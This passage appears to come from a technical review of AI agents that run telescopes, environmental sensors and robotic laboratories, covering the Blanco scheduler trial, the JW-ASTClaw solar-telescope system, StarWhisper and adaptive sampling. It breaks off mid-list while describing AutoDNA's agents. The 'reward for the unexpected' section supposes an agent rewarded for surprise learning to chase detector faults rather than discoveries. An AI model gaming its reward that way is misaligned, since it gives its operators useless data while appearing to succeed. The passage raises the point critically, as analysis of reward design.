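Trying out a cloned policy is less risky on a telescope than on a tokamak, because a poor choice of target usually wastes a few minutes and breaks nothing. Those minutes still matter, because astronomers may wait months for time on a large telescope and can't repeat the night if the data turn out too poor, as Rachel Hur of the Blanco trial points out in the University of Chicago's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026).

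### Choosing the next target

A survey telescope photographs thousands of patches of sky, called fields, and its scheduler has to pick the next one every couple of minutes. Each field rises in the east and sets in the west. Light from a field near the horizon crosses more air, which dims and blurs it. Astronomers measure the amount of air by the airmass, which is 1 for a field straight overhead and about 1.5 for one 42° above the horizon. Moonlight brightens the sky, more in blue light than in red, so the scheduler also chooses a colour filter. Clouds come and go, and turning the telescope, or slewing, takes time. The Blanco telescope needs about four minutes to turn 100°, long enough for two ordinary exposures.

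Each choice also affects the later ones. Suppose two fields need an hour each. An hour on the western field is worth 0.8 now but only 0.5 later, when the field will be low in the sky. An hour on the eastern field is worth 0.9 now and 1.0 later. A scheduler that starts with the field worth more now gets 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, while one that starts in the west gets 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. Comparing every order is easy with two fields, but twenty fields have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and clouds can make the best one unworkable.

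Most surveys use rules to decide where to point the telescope. The Dark Energy Survey spent six years photographing about 1,700 fields with the Blanco telescope in Chile, roughly ten times in each of five filters. Its scheduler, obstac, followed rules that experts had written and adjusted. The height of the Moon and the brightness of the sky largely determined the filter. The rules also favoured covering the area evenly, because always choosing the best available field would leave other parts of the map almost empty. An astronomer who dislikes a choice can find the rule behind it and change it, which is much harder with a neural network.

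### What an exposure is worth

To compare schedulers, Hur and colleagues use the effective exposure time factor:

t_eff = η² (0.9 / FWHM)² (b_dark / b)

Here η is the fraction of light that gets through the air, FWHM is the width of a star's blurred image in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree), *b* is the brightness of the sky, and b_dark is the brightness of a reference dark sky.

The formula comes from comparing a star's light with the random fluctuations in the sky's glow. In an exposure of length *t*, the light collected from a star is proportional to ηt. The sky light mixed in with it is proportional to b × FWHM² × t, because the area of the blurred image is proportional to FWHM². The fluctuations in the sky light are proportional to the square root of that amount. Dividing the star's light by the fluctuations and squaring the result gives a number proportional to η²t / (b × FWHM²). An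 image blurred to twice the width therefore needs four times the exposure to show the same star equally well.

Suppose 90% of the light gets through, the blur is 1.1 arcseconds and the sky is 1.2 times as bright as the reference:

t_eff = 0.9² × (0.9 / 1.1)² × (1 / 1.2) ≈ 0.81 × 0.67 × 0.83 ≈ 0.45

A 90-second exposure is then worth about 41 seconds under the reference conditions.

### The Blanco trial

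Hur's team trained a policy by behaviour cloning on obstac's decisions. The archive covered 689 nights. The team used 553 for training and kept 68 for the final tests. They never gave the policy obstac's rules or any score for data quality.

The team divided the sky above the horizon into 6,080 patches, each about as large as the camera's view. With five filters, that makes 30,400 possible actions, though the software permits only those with an unfinished field. The policy is a small neural network. Its inputs include the airmass of each patch, the length of the slew, the distance to the Moon, the time until the patch sets, and the blur in images from the last 15 minutes. The network scores every permitted action, and the telescope carries out the highest-scoring one.

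| Test | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | The policy chose an action in situations that obstac had faced | Same filter in 61.4% of cases, same patch in 24.3%, within 5° in 81.3% |
| Replayed nights | Each choice by the policy led to the next simulated situation | t_eff per exposure 6.9 ± 3.4% lower than obstac's |
| Real telescope | The policy controlled the Blanco for half a night | 149 exposures in 5.2 hours, average t_eff 0.75 |

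The agreement in the first test understates how well the policy copied obstac. In similar conditions, obstac often used either of two neighbouring filters, and it had several equally good patches to choose from, so no copy could match it every time. Both sets of choices had an average t_eff of 0.672. The only clear difference was in the slews, which averaged 1.65° for the policy and 4.72° for obstac.

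This small difference probably caused the loss in the second test. Suppose obstac makes a long slew a fifth of the time, to one of 100 equally likely distant patches. A policy that has learned this perfectly gives each distant patch a probability of 0.2%, while the adjacent patch might get 5%. Because the policy always takes the most probable action, it picks the adjacent patch every time and never makes a long slew. Hur and colleagues found signs of this in their policy. Its probabilities implied slews much like obstac's, but the slews it chose were much shorter. In the replays, the telescope tended to stay on a region as that region set, and the loss grew through the night, as it would if errors were compounding.

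The policy still collected about 50% more effective exposure per field than random choice. Its total effective exposure was close to obstac's, perhaps because short slews left time for more pictures, but the policy covered the sky less evenly.

The live trial took place in the second half of the night of 24 June 2026. The average t_eff of 0.75 was higher than in the archive, but the weather was unusually good for the season and nobody ran obstac that night for comparison, so the result can't show that the policy schedules better than obstac. A fair test would alternate the two schedulers. The t_eff of individual exposures had a standard deviation of 0.26, so by the replication formula in the second section, detecting a loss of 6.9% would take about 200 exposures by each scheduler, or nearly three half-nights in total. Neighbouring exposures share the same weather, so the test would actually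 need more exposures than this.

Alex Drlica-Wagner, who co-led the project, told the University of Chicago that the system's performance was comparable to a human's. But the paper compares it with a program called obstac and doesn't measure how well an astronomer would have done. The university's announcement also mentions two observing runs and 13 years of training data, while the paper reports one half-night and six years.

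The policy used new readings to choose each field, but it had no reward and its weights stayed fixed, so it learned nothing on the telescope. The trial shows that a cloned scheduler can run a major telescope for a few hours. The software that connects it to the telescope will also work with other policies.

Hur's team plans to use reinforcement learning next, training on archived nights with some of the decisions changed. An archive of telescope data suits this better than a reactor's log does, because the team can use the blur measured in one direction to calculate what it would have been in another. When they estimated t_eff for recorded exposures this way, the estimates were too low by only 0.003 on average, with a typical scatter of 0.064. The main weakness is that the calculation spreads cloud evenly over the sky, so the replay would not penalize a schedule for pointing into a cloud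 bank.

Other groups have mostly trained schedulers in simulation. Ting's 2025 review, *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, describes reinforcement learning for telescope operations as promising but still developing.

### JW-ASTClaw on a solar telescope

A solar telescope always has the same target, so its agent chooses what kind of image to take and when to pause. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents for a solar telescope at Ganyu, on the Chinese coast. The telescope watches for flares, which are sudden eruptions that can disrupt satellites and radio. A rule-based program had previously run it for two and a half years, but that program could only tell clear skies from cloudy ones and couldn't detect flares.

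The new system has three layers, for perception, decision and execution. The perception layer has three agents. One checks new images for damage from wind and cloud, one watches the sky around the Sun, and one looks for active regions, the magnetically disturbed areas where flares occur. Each agent runs an image-analysis program with fixed thresholds, and a language model turns the result into advice with a confidence score. For example, the sky program examines a circle 30 times as wide as the Sun. If more than 60% of the inner part is dark, the status is "blocked". If the inner part is mostly clear but more than 40% of the area ahead of the Sun is dark, the status is "approaching".

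Another language model, MiniMax M2.7, combines the advice and decides what the telescope should do. If a cloud is approaching while a flare looks likely, it can switch the telescope to a rapid mode that takes images every two seconds at five exposure levels, and set it to pause when the cloud arrives. The execution layer converts the decision into commands for the telescope's seven subsystems, and the whole process takes less than five seconds.

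Six safety layers stand between the model and a damaged telescope:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Restricts the model to the task and to a set output format |
| Agent software | Rejects output in any other format |
| Central control program | Rejects commands that break physical limits |
| Subsystem software | Checks ranges for wavelength, exposure and scan speed |
| Electronics | Limit voltage, current and timing |
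| Mechanical parts | Stop excessive movement and cut the power if parts overheat |

The first two layers only make a bad command less likely. The other four should protect the equipment even if the model outputs nonsense, because they don't depend on its judgement. None of the six can catch a permitted command that is a bad idea, such as taking routine images during a flare. The published validation doesn't include a test of the layers with dangerous commands.

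If the connection to the main language model fails, the system falls back in stages. After three failed calls in a row, the perception agents switch to plain summaries of their data, and a smaller model at the station is supposed to make the decisions. If that model fails too, the old rule-based program takes over, and after that a person does. The fallback starts when a model stops responding, so a model that responds promptly with poor decisions stays in control. The system could therefore perform worse than the old program, although Tong and colleagues write that the fallback makes this impossible.

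Another problem with the second stage is that the station hasn't had the hardware to compare the smaller model with the main one. Yet the team intends to disconnect the telescope from outside networks in regular use, so the smaller model would normally make the decisions.

### Archive tests and live operation

The team installed the system in April 2026, but most of the validation used older data. On ten dates, the sky program detected every cloud that covered the Sun, with no false alarms. The wind check flagged 29 of 176 magnetic images, which matched a manual inspection. The active-region program found 102 regions on ten dates, compared with 100 in official American reports.

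These tests can leave errors undetected because a missed region and a false one cancel out in the total. The team matched positions precisely on only four dates, all with counts that already agreed. They also adjusted some thresholds after adding data from other seasons, so the tests were not fully independent. They acknowledge that the thresholds may fit this site too closely.

The archive tests mainly measure the image-analysis programs, which would work equally well without a language model. The team reports that the system translated and carried out its test commands correctly, but doesn't say how many flares the system caught in live operation or compare the data from before and after April. Anyone deciding whether to replace a rule-based scheduler would need those figures.

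### Whether the memory learns from the sky

Each perception agent stores lessons from earlier days, and each lesson has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. When the deciding model adopts the agent's advice, the weight rises to

w + 0.1(1 − w)

When it rejects the advice, the weight falls to 0.85w. Starting from 0.5, one adoption raises the weight to 0.55 and one rejection lowers it to 0.425. If the model adopts a fraction *p* of the advice, the weight settles on average at

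w = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.15(1 − p))

This is 0.86 for an agent whose advice the model adopts 90% of the time, and 0.40 for one whose advice it adopts 50% of the time. The formula does not account for whether the advice was right.

So the feedback comes from another model. Suppose the sky agent correctly warns of cloud ten times, but the deciding model rejects every warning because it prefers to keep watching a possible flare. The weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. A nightly program also lowers the weights of lessons connected with rejected advice, which would reduce it further. If the deciding model accepted ten false warnings instead, the weight would rise to 0.83.

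The deciding model works from reports based on real images, so its decisions do reflect some information from the sky. But a grounded reward would check the advice against what happened. If the sky agent reports an approaching cloud, the same camera will show within minutes whether the cloud has covered the Sun. Using data it already collects, the system could raise the weight after a correct warning and lower it after a false one. Tong and colleagues say the memory needs more time in operation before it measurably improves the advice, so there is no evidence yet that it learns anything useful.

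### StarWhisper and its supernova survey

StarWhisper is an older system with a more modest task. In *StarWhisper Telescope*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) connected the language model Qwen-2.5 to ten amateur telescopes at four sites in China. The telescopes search nearby galaxies for supernovae, or exploding stars. A central agent calls separate programs that draw up each night's target lists, load them into the telescopes, check the weather and process the images. An astronomer reviews the lists before the telescopes receive them, so the system as a whole isn't a closed loop. New images do influence the next night's plan, because software subtracts an old image of each galaxy from the new one, and any galaxy where something has appeared goes back on the list.

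A doctoral student took an hour to an hour and a half to plan one telescope's night, while the system takes less than a minute. Most of that gain probably comes from ordinary software, which filters the catalogue by height above the horizon and distance from the Moon. A script without a language model would be a better comparison than a student. The system's plans included more galaxies than the student's manual plans but covered less sky in total, because the fields of the wider telescopes overlapped.

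The team lists nine detected objects, most of which other surveys had reported first. The first few detections came about a day after those reports, and later ones came within hours. The first object identified through StarWhisper itself, in January 2025, was probably a flaring star.

The team also repeated six common requests for two days to measure how reliably the agent used its tools. About 70% of the 4,194 tool calls succeeded. Planning always worked, but loading a plan into the telescopes worked about 30% of the time, mainly because of slow network connections. To avoid damaging anything, the team excluded the commands that start and stop observations, so the 70% figure omits some of the most important commands.

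The domes are not automated either. Some of the telescopes stand on villagers' roofs. When it rains, the agent can stop the observations, but a resident has to close the dome.

### Proposed arrays run by agents

StarWhisper is partly preparation for a planned array of 60 one-metre telescopes, which its designers estimate would otherwise need more than 200 people to operate. In *The Time Domain Telescope*, Groot, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) propose 100 two-metre telescopes at one main site, with smaller stations around the world. Each telescope would have its own agent, and other agents would handle scheduling, data and maintenance. If a star exploded, the scheduling agent could redirect one telescope within ten seconds and then reschedule the rest. This kind of scheduling doesn't exist yet, according to the proposal, and the team plans to test it first on four existing telescopes in Chile.

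Paneque, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *RevolIACT*, propose 10 to 14 stations that detect high-energy gamma rays. A central agent would pass a target from one station to the next as the Earth turns. The team found that 14 stations could have observed 61% of 4,401 past gamma-ray bursts from the first moment, compared with 17% for the two sites of the large observatory now under construction. This gain comes from having telescopes in many time zones, so it would be the same with any competent scheduler.

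Agents might add more by choosing which alerts to follow. The Rubin Observatory in Chile alone should produce around ten million a night, too many for people to read. But Paneque and colleagues leave the ranking of alerts to future work, and they cite StarWhisper and JW-ASTClaw as evidence that language models can run telescopes. They also mention older networks that placed observations and followed up alerts automatically without language models, one of them before 2010. Neither proposal tests whether a language model would schedule an array better than the older software.

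### A reward for the unexpected

The factor t_eff would make a convenient reward, because software can calculate it soon after each exposure. But it measures only how good the conditions were, so a sharp picture of an empty field scores higher than a blurred picture of something nobody has seen before.

An agent could instead aim for expected information gain, as Wei and colleagues propose. This works when the agent's hypotheses include the right explanation. Otherwise, that explanation has a probability of zero, and under Bayes's rule no evidence can raise it. Ting mentions fast radio bursts, millisecond flashes that fitted no known category. An agent choosing among known kinds of radio source would have had no reason to look for them. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" helps only if someone can say how probable each observation would be under it.

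Another option is to reward surprise, measured as −log₂ P, where P is the probability of an image given everything already known. But an agent rewarded this way would learn to seek out detector faults, because instruments malfunction much more often than astronomers discover new kinds of object. Suppose a fault spoils one image in a thousand and a new kind of object appears in one in a billion. The reward is then about 10 bits for a fault and 30 for a discovery. Over a million images, the agent can expect 10,000 bits from faults and 0.03 from discoveries.

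The software could withhold the reward until a second telescope confirmed the object, but few new objects get that confirmation. According to Groot and colleagues, astronomers take an identifying spectrum of at most 10% of new transient objects and study no more than 1% in detail. An agent rewarded this way would also learn to prefer objects that are easy to confirm.

A rule may protect unexpected discoveries better than a reward would. For example, the telescope could spend a tenth of each night on fields chosen at random, regardless of the agent's policy. Obstac favored even coverage, which had a similar effect, but the cloned policy covered the sky less evenly. Random fields would rarely lead to discoveries quickly. A radio telescope in Australia recorded the first known fast radio burst in 2001, during a search for pulsars, but astronomers didn't notice it until they went back through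 the archive six years later.

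## Agents that place and read environmental sensors

Most environmental sensors monitor passively, taking readings at set times in a set place regardless of the last reading. In adaptive sampling, an agent uses earlier readings to choose where, when or how often to measure next.

An agent's choices depend on the platform. At a station on a pole, it can turn the camera or change how often the station records. On a boat, a drone or an underwater vehicle, it can also choose the route. The survey *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (2025) cites drone planners for measuring air quality and mapping terrain. A satellite can't leave its orbit, but an agent can choose where some satellites point.

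Changing only when a sensor records can make a large difference to what it captures. Sage is an American network of more than 100 stations with cameras, microphones, weather instruments and computers that analyse the data on site. In *Multi-Node Lightning Localization & Wildfire Ignition Watch*, Watson (2026) found that the stations' microphones, which record short clips, had captured only 0.6% to 2.3% of storms' duration. Watson built a controller that switches to continuous recording when forecasts and radar suggest a storm is coming. In a replay of real storm data, it switched 145 minutes before the first local flash. It has not yet controlled any live stations.

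### Choosing a set of places

A good set of sensors gives readings that remove as much uncertainty as possible about the whole area. Suppose a lake has three possible sensor sites in a line, with A and C at the ends and B in the middle. The temperature at each site has a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The correlation between temperatures is 0.8 for neighbouring sites and 0.5 for the two ends. By the information formula used earlier for recipes, one sensor at any site gives ½ log₂(1 + 4/1) ≈ 1.16 bits.

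Once there is a sensor at A, its reading also gives information about B. The variance at B falls from 4 to

4 − (0.8 × 4)² / (4 + 1) ≈ 1.95

so a sensor at B now adds only ½ log₂(1 + 1.95) ≈ 0.78 bits. With sensors at both ends, B adds even less:

| Sensors already in place | What a sensor at B adds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16 bits |
| A | 0.78 bits |
| A and C | 0.53 bits |

Mathematicians call these diminishing returns submodularity. It matters because trying every combination to find the best set is usually impractical. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) gives the example of choosing 20 sites out of 100, where an exhaustive search would take on the order of 10²⁰ calculations. A greedy method, which adds the site that helps most at each step and never moves an earlier choice, needs 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810.

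Greedy choice can miss the best set. In the lake, all three sites tie for first place, so the program may start with B. The best pair it can then choose gives 1.94 bits, which is 88% of the 2.20 bits from A and C. There is a limit to how far greedy choice can fall below the best value.

To see why, suppose the best possible set has *k* sensors and a value of OPT. At any point, adding that whole set to the sensors already chosen would close the gap to OPT. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of its *k* sensors must close 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy method picks a sensor at least that good. Each choice therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the previous gap, and after *k* choices the value is at least

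[1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT

This is 75% of the best value for two sensors and 64% for twenty. It never falls below 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

The proof requires that an extra sensor never reduces the value, that returns diminish, and that the only limit is the number of sensors. Krause, Singh and Guestrin, who applied the guarantee to sensor placement in 2008, measured how much the chosen sites reveal about the unchosen ones. That quantity can fall as sensors are added, because fewer unchosen sites remain. As *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots* (2014) explains, their result therefore needs a fine enough grid of candidate sites and a reasonably well-behaved Gaussian process, and it guarantees 63% of the best value minus a small error. In *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, Crowley and Esnaola (2024) prove a version without the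 error term, which measures information about the whole network, including the places that have sensors.

The 63% refers to information as the model calculates it. If an underwater ridge separates A from B, the assumed correlation of 0.8 is wrong, and so is the value the model calculates for every set. Spacing the sensors evenly avoids relying on a detailed model, but *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes* (2022) points out that this wastes sensors where conditions vary little.

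The guarantee also fails when one sensor has to travel between the sites. Suppose a boat has enough charge for 10 km. A site 10 km to the south is worth 1.1 bits, and ten independent sites between 9 and 10 km to the north are worth 1 bit each. A greedy planner sends the boat south and gets 1.1 bits, when it could have gotten 10 by sending it north. *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots* shows that such a planner can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best route.

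### Changing the route during a survey

A vehicle doesn't always benefit from changing its plan along the way. If the goal is only an accurate map, software can plan the whole route before departure because, as with the 96-well plate, a Gaussian process with known settings gives the uncertainty in advance.

*Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) reports a trial off Barbados in which a laptop planned a route for the Aqua2, an underwater vehicle with six flippers, to map the depth of the sea floor. Strong currents pushed the vehicle off the route, and the planner also did not account for limits on how the vehicle could turn. The team updated the map with the measurements only after the run.

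Replanning helps when the settings are uncertain. In *Schur-MI* (2026), a boat on a lake re-estimated how quickly the depth changed from place to place, then chose new points to visit. The trial shows that a small onboard computer can replan a route, but the resulting depth map doesn't seem to have been very good. Its typical error was 0.60 m compared with a dense survey. Its standardised error was 4.54, and if that measure has its usual meaning, guessing the average depth everywhere would have given an error of only about 1.

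Replanning also helps when some readings are more valuable than others. Govindarajan, Naveed and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity-Driven Adaptive Mission Planning for a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vessel*, tested this on Jordan Lake in North Carolina. Their boat, a solar-powered SeaTrac SP-48, looked for places where the wind was close to the rated speed of a wind turbine. The planner gives each place a "clarity" between 0 and 1:

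q = 1 / (1 + variance of the wind estimate)

It also gives each place a target, which is highest where the estimated wind μ is close to the rated speed w:

q_target = q_rated × exp[−λ(μ − w)²]

The constant λ determines how strongly the planner favours such places. The boat then tries to divide its time among areas in proportion to how far each area's clarity falls short of the target. Clarity decays between visits because the wind changes. With the team's time scale of 15 minutes, the correlation between the wind at a spot now and an hour later is only about 2%.

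The baseline was a fixed back-and-forth route on the same day. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the difference between the measured wind and the rated speed, in metres per second. The last two columns combine these into a typical (root-mean-square) distance from the rated speed.

| Run | Adaptive route | Fixed route | Typical distance, adaptive | Typical distance, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
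| 90 minutes, constant speed | 0.08 ± 2.15 | 0.53 ± 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| 90 minutes, variable speed | −0.89 ± 1.60 | 1.18 ± 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.48 |
| 3 hours, variable speed | 0.05 ± 2.01 | 0.85 ± 2.64 | 2.01 | 2.77 |

The averages make the adaptive route look much better than it was, because readings 2 m/s too high and 2 m/s too low cancel out. The typical distance between its readings and the rated speed was about a quarter smaller in two comparisons and no smaller in the other. There was only one run of each kind, and the wind could change between runs on the same day. Govindarajan and colleagues don't claim that the boat produced a better map of the wind.

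The simulations suggest that adapting may produce a worse map. Across 36 combinations of wind conditions, adapting raised the share of readings near the rated speed by an average of 15.5 percentage points, but it also raised the error of the whole map by 3.4%. In 35 of the 36, the boat ended further from the correct clarity targets, which the planner was supposed to reach. The planner sets its targets from its own wind estimate, so if that estimate wrongly makes an unvisited area look uninteresting, the boat may never take the readings that would correct it. Reserving part of each trip for random places, like the random telescope fields in the previous section, would reduce this problem.

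### Power, contact and the loss of a vehicle

The SeaTrac's motor uses power in proportion to the cube of the boat's speed. In Govindarajan and colleagues' model, the motor uses 83u³ watts at a speed of *u* metres per second, the electronics use another 10 watts, and the battery holds 6,500 watt-hours. Without sunlight, the boat could travel for about 6 hours at its top speed of 2.3 m/s and cover 52 km. At half that speed, it could travel for 47 hours and cover 195 km. The planner can therefore collect more readings by slowing the boat down, but the wind may change before the boat takes them.

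An underwater vehicle has less contact with people than a boat does. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so vehicles usually communicate by sound, which is slow. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte image takes more than two hours to send. The vehicle also can't receive GPS signals underwater, so its estimate of its position gets worse over time. If that estimate drifts by 200 metres, the vehicle may try to return to a place and record a difference only because it is measuring somewhere else.

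If the vehicle disappears, so do the readings it hasn't sent. Suppose that surfacing to send them costs *c* hours of measurement, and that the chance of losing the vehicle is *p* per hour. If it surfaces every *T* hours, the cost per hour is

c/T + pT/2

The second term accounts for the T/2 hours of unsent readings that the vehicle carries on average. The expected loss is lowest when T = √(2c/p). If surfacing takes half an hour and the risk of losing the vehicle is one in a thousand per hour, it should surface about every 32 hours. This calculation includes the lost data but not the price of the vehicle.

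In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) write from experience at a NATO research centre that much of the effort in sea trials goes into diagnosing faults, interpreting telemetry and adjusting missions. They suggest using language models to help with this work while conventional software keeps control of the vehicle, but they do not test this experimentally.

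### Satellites that look ahead

Agents on satellites are older than language models. NASA's Autonomous Sciencecraft software ran on the Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite from the mid-2000s until the satellite's retirement in 2017. It checked the satellite's latest images for eruptions, floods and changes in ice, and could schedule another observation on a later orbit.

In 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested a faster version called dynamic targeting, in which a satellite checks the ground ahead and chooses what to photograph during the same pass. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. It has only one camera, so the whole satellite tilts 40 to 50 degrees forward, takes a picture, then tilts back.

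A neural network marks the clouds in the picture, and the software picks the strip with the least cloud. Both steps must finish within about six seconds, because the satellite will pass over the area 60 to 90 seconds after the first picture and still needs roughly a minute to turn. The software also corrects for the Earth's rotation, which can move the target sideways by about 42 km in 90 seconds.

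The first test took place in mid-July 2025. According to NASA, the process took less than 90 seconds without human involvement, and no satellite had previously used onboard AI to look ahead and choose where to point. Japan's GOSAT-2 already steered its greenhouse-gas instrument away from clouds. JPL had flown eight tests by the end of August. They show that the satellite can complete the sequence in time, but not how many more clear pictures it gets than one that always points straight down.

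CogniSAT-6 had already analysed images on board without using the results to aim its camera. In November 2024, for example, it found that 21% of an area near Valencia was flooded, according to JPL (2025). Such reports can reach people quickly, but the satellite still photographs what was originally planned.

More recent work aims to plan further ahead. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) adds data from satellites that stay above one point on the equator and can observe weather well beyond the area an orbiting satellite will reach in the next 90 seconds. JPL has also planned a year-long demonstration in 2026–2027 in which several satellites share tasks. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) notes that few existing satellites have instruments that can turn quickly, so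 many couldn't take part in work like this.

### Real change or a faulty sensor

Sensors left outdoors deteriorate through drift, a slow change in how a sensor responds to the same conditions, and fouling, the build-up of algae, mud or barnacles on it. Some cloudiness sensors shine a light through the water and measure how much arrives, so algae on the sensor's window produce the same reading as muddier water.

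An agent can compare the suspect sensor with a clean, recently calibrated probe in the same water:

| Cause of a change in the readings | What the clean probe shows | What happens after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | The same change | The readings stay changed |
| Fouling | The old level | The readings return to the old level |
| Drift | The old level | The difference remains |
| Stuck sensor | Normal variation | The readings stay constant |

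The agent can also use the probe to correct old readings. Suppose the probe shows a cloudiness of 4 on one day and 10 on another, while the station shows 5 and 14. If the error follows a straight line, the station's reading is 1.5 times the true value minus 1. A station reading of 11 then means a true value of (11 + 1) / 1.5 = 8. With only the first comparison, the agent would have subtracted 1 and got 10.

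Two sensors that have been in the same water for the same time may both be fouled, so their agreement is weak evidence that their readings are correct. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) argues that researchers should compare whole procedures, including reference standards, rinsing and repeated readings, because a reading from a probe isn't enough on its own.

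On a moving vehicle, sensor drift can look like a difference between places. If a boat travels north for three hours while its thermometer drifts upward by 0.3 °C, its map shows warmer water in the north. An adaptive agent looking for warm water would then keep heading north. Returning to an earlier point reveals the drift, as long as the water temperature there hasn't changed.

Watson's project used lightning records from two weather satellites as an independent check on a program that searched a station's audio for thunder. The program confidently identified thunder 17 times in recordings from before a 2025 wildfire in Wyoming, but the satellites had detected no matching lightning for any of them. Watson then used the satellite records to calculate when thunder should have reached the station. For example, thunder from a flash 20.4 km away should have taken about 60 seconds to arrive, and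 the recording has a thunderclap at that moment. This method recovered 22 thunderclaps that rain had hidden. They all come from one storm, and no independent lightning network has confirmed them yet.

The network's records were unreliable too. Of 97 stations listed as having microphones, only 64 had ever published audio. One station's camera program produced nothing for more than 24 hours while its weather data kept arriving, so a check that the station was online would have missed the fault. Some thermometers were inside equipment boxes, and their readings could be mistaken for the outdoor temperature.

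### Language models and live sensors

Field evidence for language-model agents is limited. No published trial appears to have let such an agent choose where live environmental sensors measure and then compared its data with data collected using a simpler rule.

Language models can already read live sensors and start new measurements. *Sage MCP* describes a server that lets them look up current readings from Sage's stations, search images and submit jobs, such as measuring cloud cover at two named stations. It gives examples but does not measure how often the model chooses the right station or job. *Naiad* (2026) evaluates a similar assistant that answers questions about lakes by retrieving satellite data and running water-quality models. It reports good answers across several lakes, but answering such questions is easier than deciding what to measure.

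Watson had an agent on a real Sage station look for smoke after lightning strikes. In a test with stored images, the agent flagged a real volcanic plume and ignored the pictures chosen to confuse it. The commands to turn the camera ran only in test mode because Watson didn't have permission to control a real one. A larger language model in the cloud correctly sorted written reports by urgency in 2 to 17 seconds. But when Watson sent it pictures, the service dropped them without an error message, and the model described a building fire when the picture showed a forest. The system now sends that model only text.

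*SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026) tested language-model agents that steer a camera in simulation and on a physical device. The tests provide useful evidence about carrying out instructions, but the agents were following people's requests and didn't have to decide which observations would be most informative.

Underwater work is at an earlier stage. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) has a language model direct a vehicle in simulation. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind*, Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026) found that language models could choose sensible actions but not how long each command should run, so they left that decision to a world model that predicts the vehicle's movement.

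In the longest trial, also a simulation, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had a group of agents manage a wheat crop for 241 simulated days, using daily readings of weather, soil and nutrients (*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*). The agents did about as well as a reinforcement-learning policy in the conditions it was trained on, and better when the weather, place and soil changed. *SlowLab*, by contrast, found no benefit from readings during the season. Kaushik and colleagues gave their agents every reading every day, so the agents never had to decide what to measure or whether a sensor was broken.

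Better decisions also can't make up for a badly placed sensor. During the storm before the Wyoming fire, the nearest Sage station's camera was pointing at a cabin wall. Even if an agent had turned the camera, the smoke probably wouldn't have been visible in any direction, because the station stands low among trees and the fire started 6 km away.

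## Agents that run robotic laboratories

An agent in a robotic laboratory can make the samples it measures, but a person or a machine has to pour, heat, seal and carry them.

### The laboratory cycle

The work runs in a cycle of design, preparation, measurement and analysis. During design, software chooses the mixtures to try and calculates how much of each ingredient they need. Suppose a recipe needs a salt at 5 millimoles per litre in a reaction of 20 microlitres, and the stock bottle contains 100 millimoles per litre. The machine then has to add

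20 × 5 / 100 = 1 microlitre

A liquid handler, usually a machine that moves pipettes over a table of plates and tubes, does most of the preparation. Some models eject droplets with pulses of sound instead. A robotic arm moves the plates to the next machine, such as an incubator that keeps them warm for a day. A plate reader then shines light into each well and measures the glow, or a sequencer reads the order of bases in a DNA strand. Software converts the readings into yields, which the agent uses for the next design.

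People install and repair the equipment, fill the stock bottles, load fresh plates and pipette tips, and take away the waste. By choosing the concentration of each stock, they also limit, perhaps unintentionally, which recipes the agent can test well. If the stock in the example were ten times stronger, the machine would have to add 0.1 microlitres, which many liquid handlers can't do accurately. If it were ten times weaker, the salt solution would take up half the well.

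### Adam and Coscientist

Machines ran this cycle by themselves long before language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* credits a "robot scientist" named Adam as the first machine that could both form hypotheses about yeast genes and test them. The paper dates Adam's design to 2004 and its discoveries to 2009. Adam's logical model of yeast metabolism included reactions for which nobody knew the responsible gene. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled known genes in other species. For each candidate, it then grew yeast strains that lacked the gene and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. Manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions. A technician still had to restock Adam and remove its waste.

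Coscientist, published in 2023, replaced the specialised logic with GPT-4. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coscientist's planner breaks a synthesis goal into steps and sends commands to liquid handlers and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. In its main chemistry test, Coscientist designed and ran two well-known types of reaction. It made the decisions without help, but people carried the plates between machines.

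Adam could work only on problems that its builders had expressed in logic, whereas Coscientist could accept a new goal in ordinary English. But Coscientist relies on a language model, which provides much weaker assurance than logic that each step follows from the last.

### AutoDNA

The most ambitious recent system is AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It handles DNA and related molecules using more than 20 types of equipment, and its results appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the team's preprint on an earlier version, explains the method in detail but has slightly different figures.

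A user types a request, and six language-model agents divide the work:

- Four plan the chemistry. One designs the procedure, one searches the literature, one checks which reagents are in stock, and one suggests why a disappointing result happened.
- One writes code for the instruments.
- One schedules and runs the code, then checks the results.

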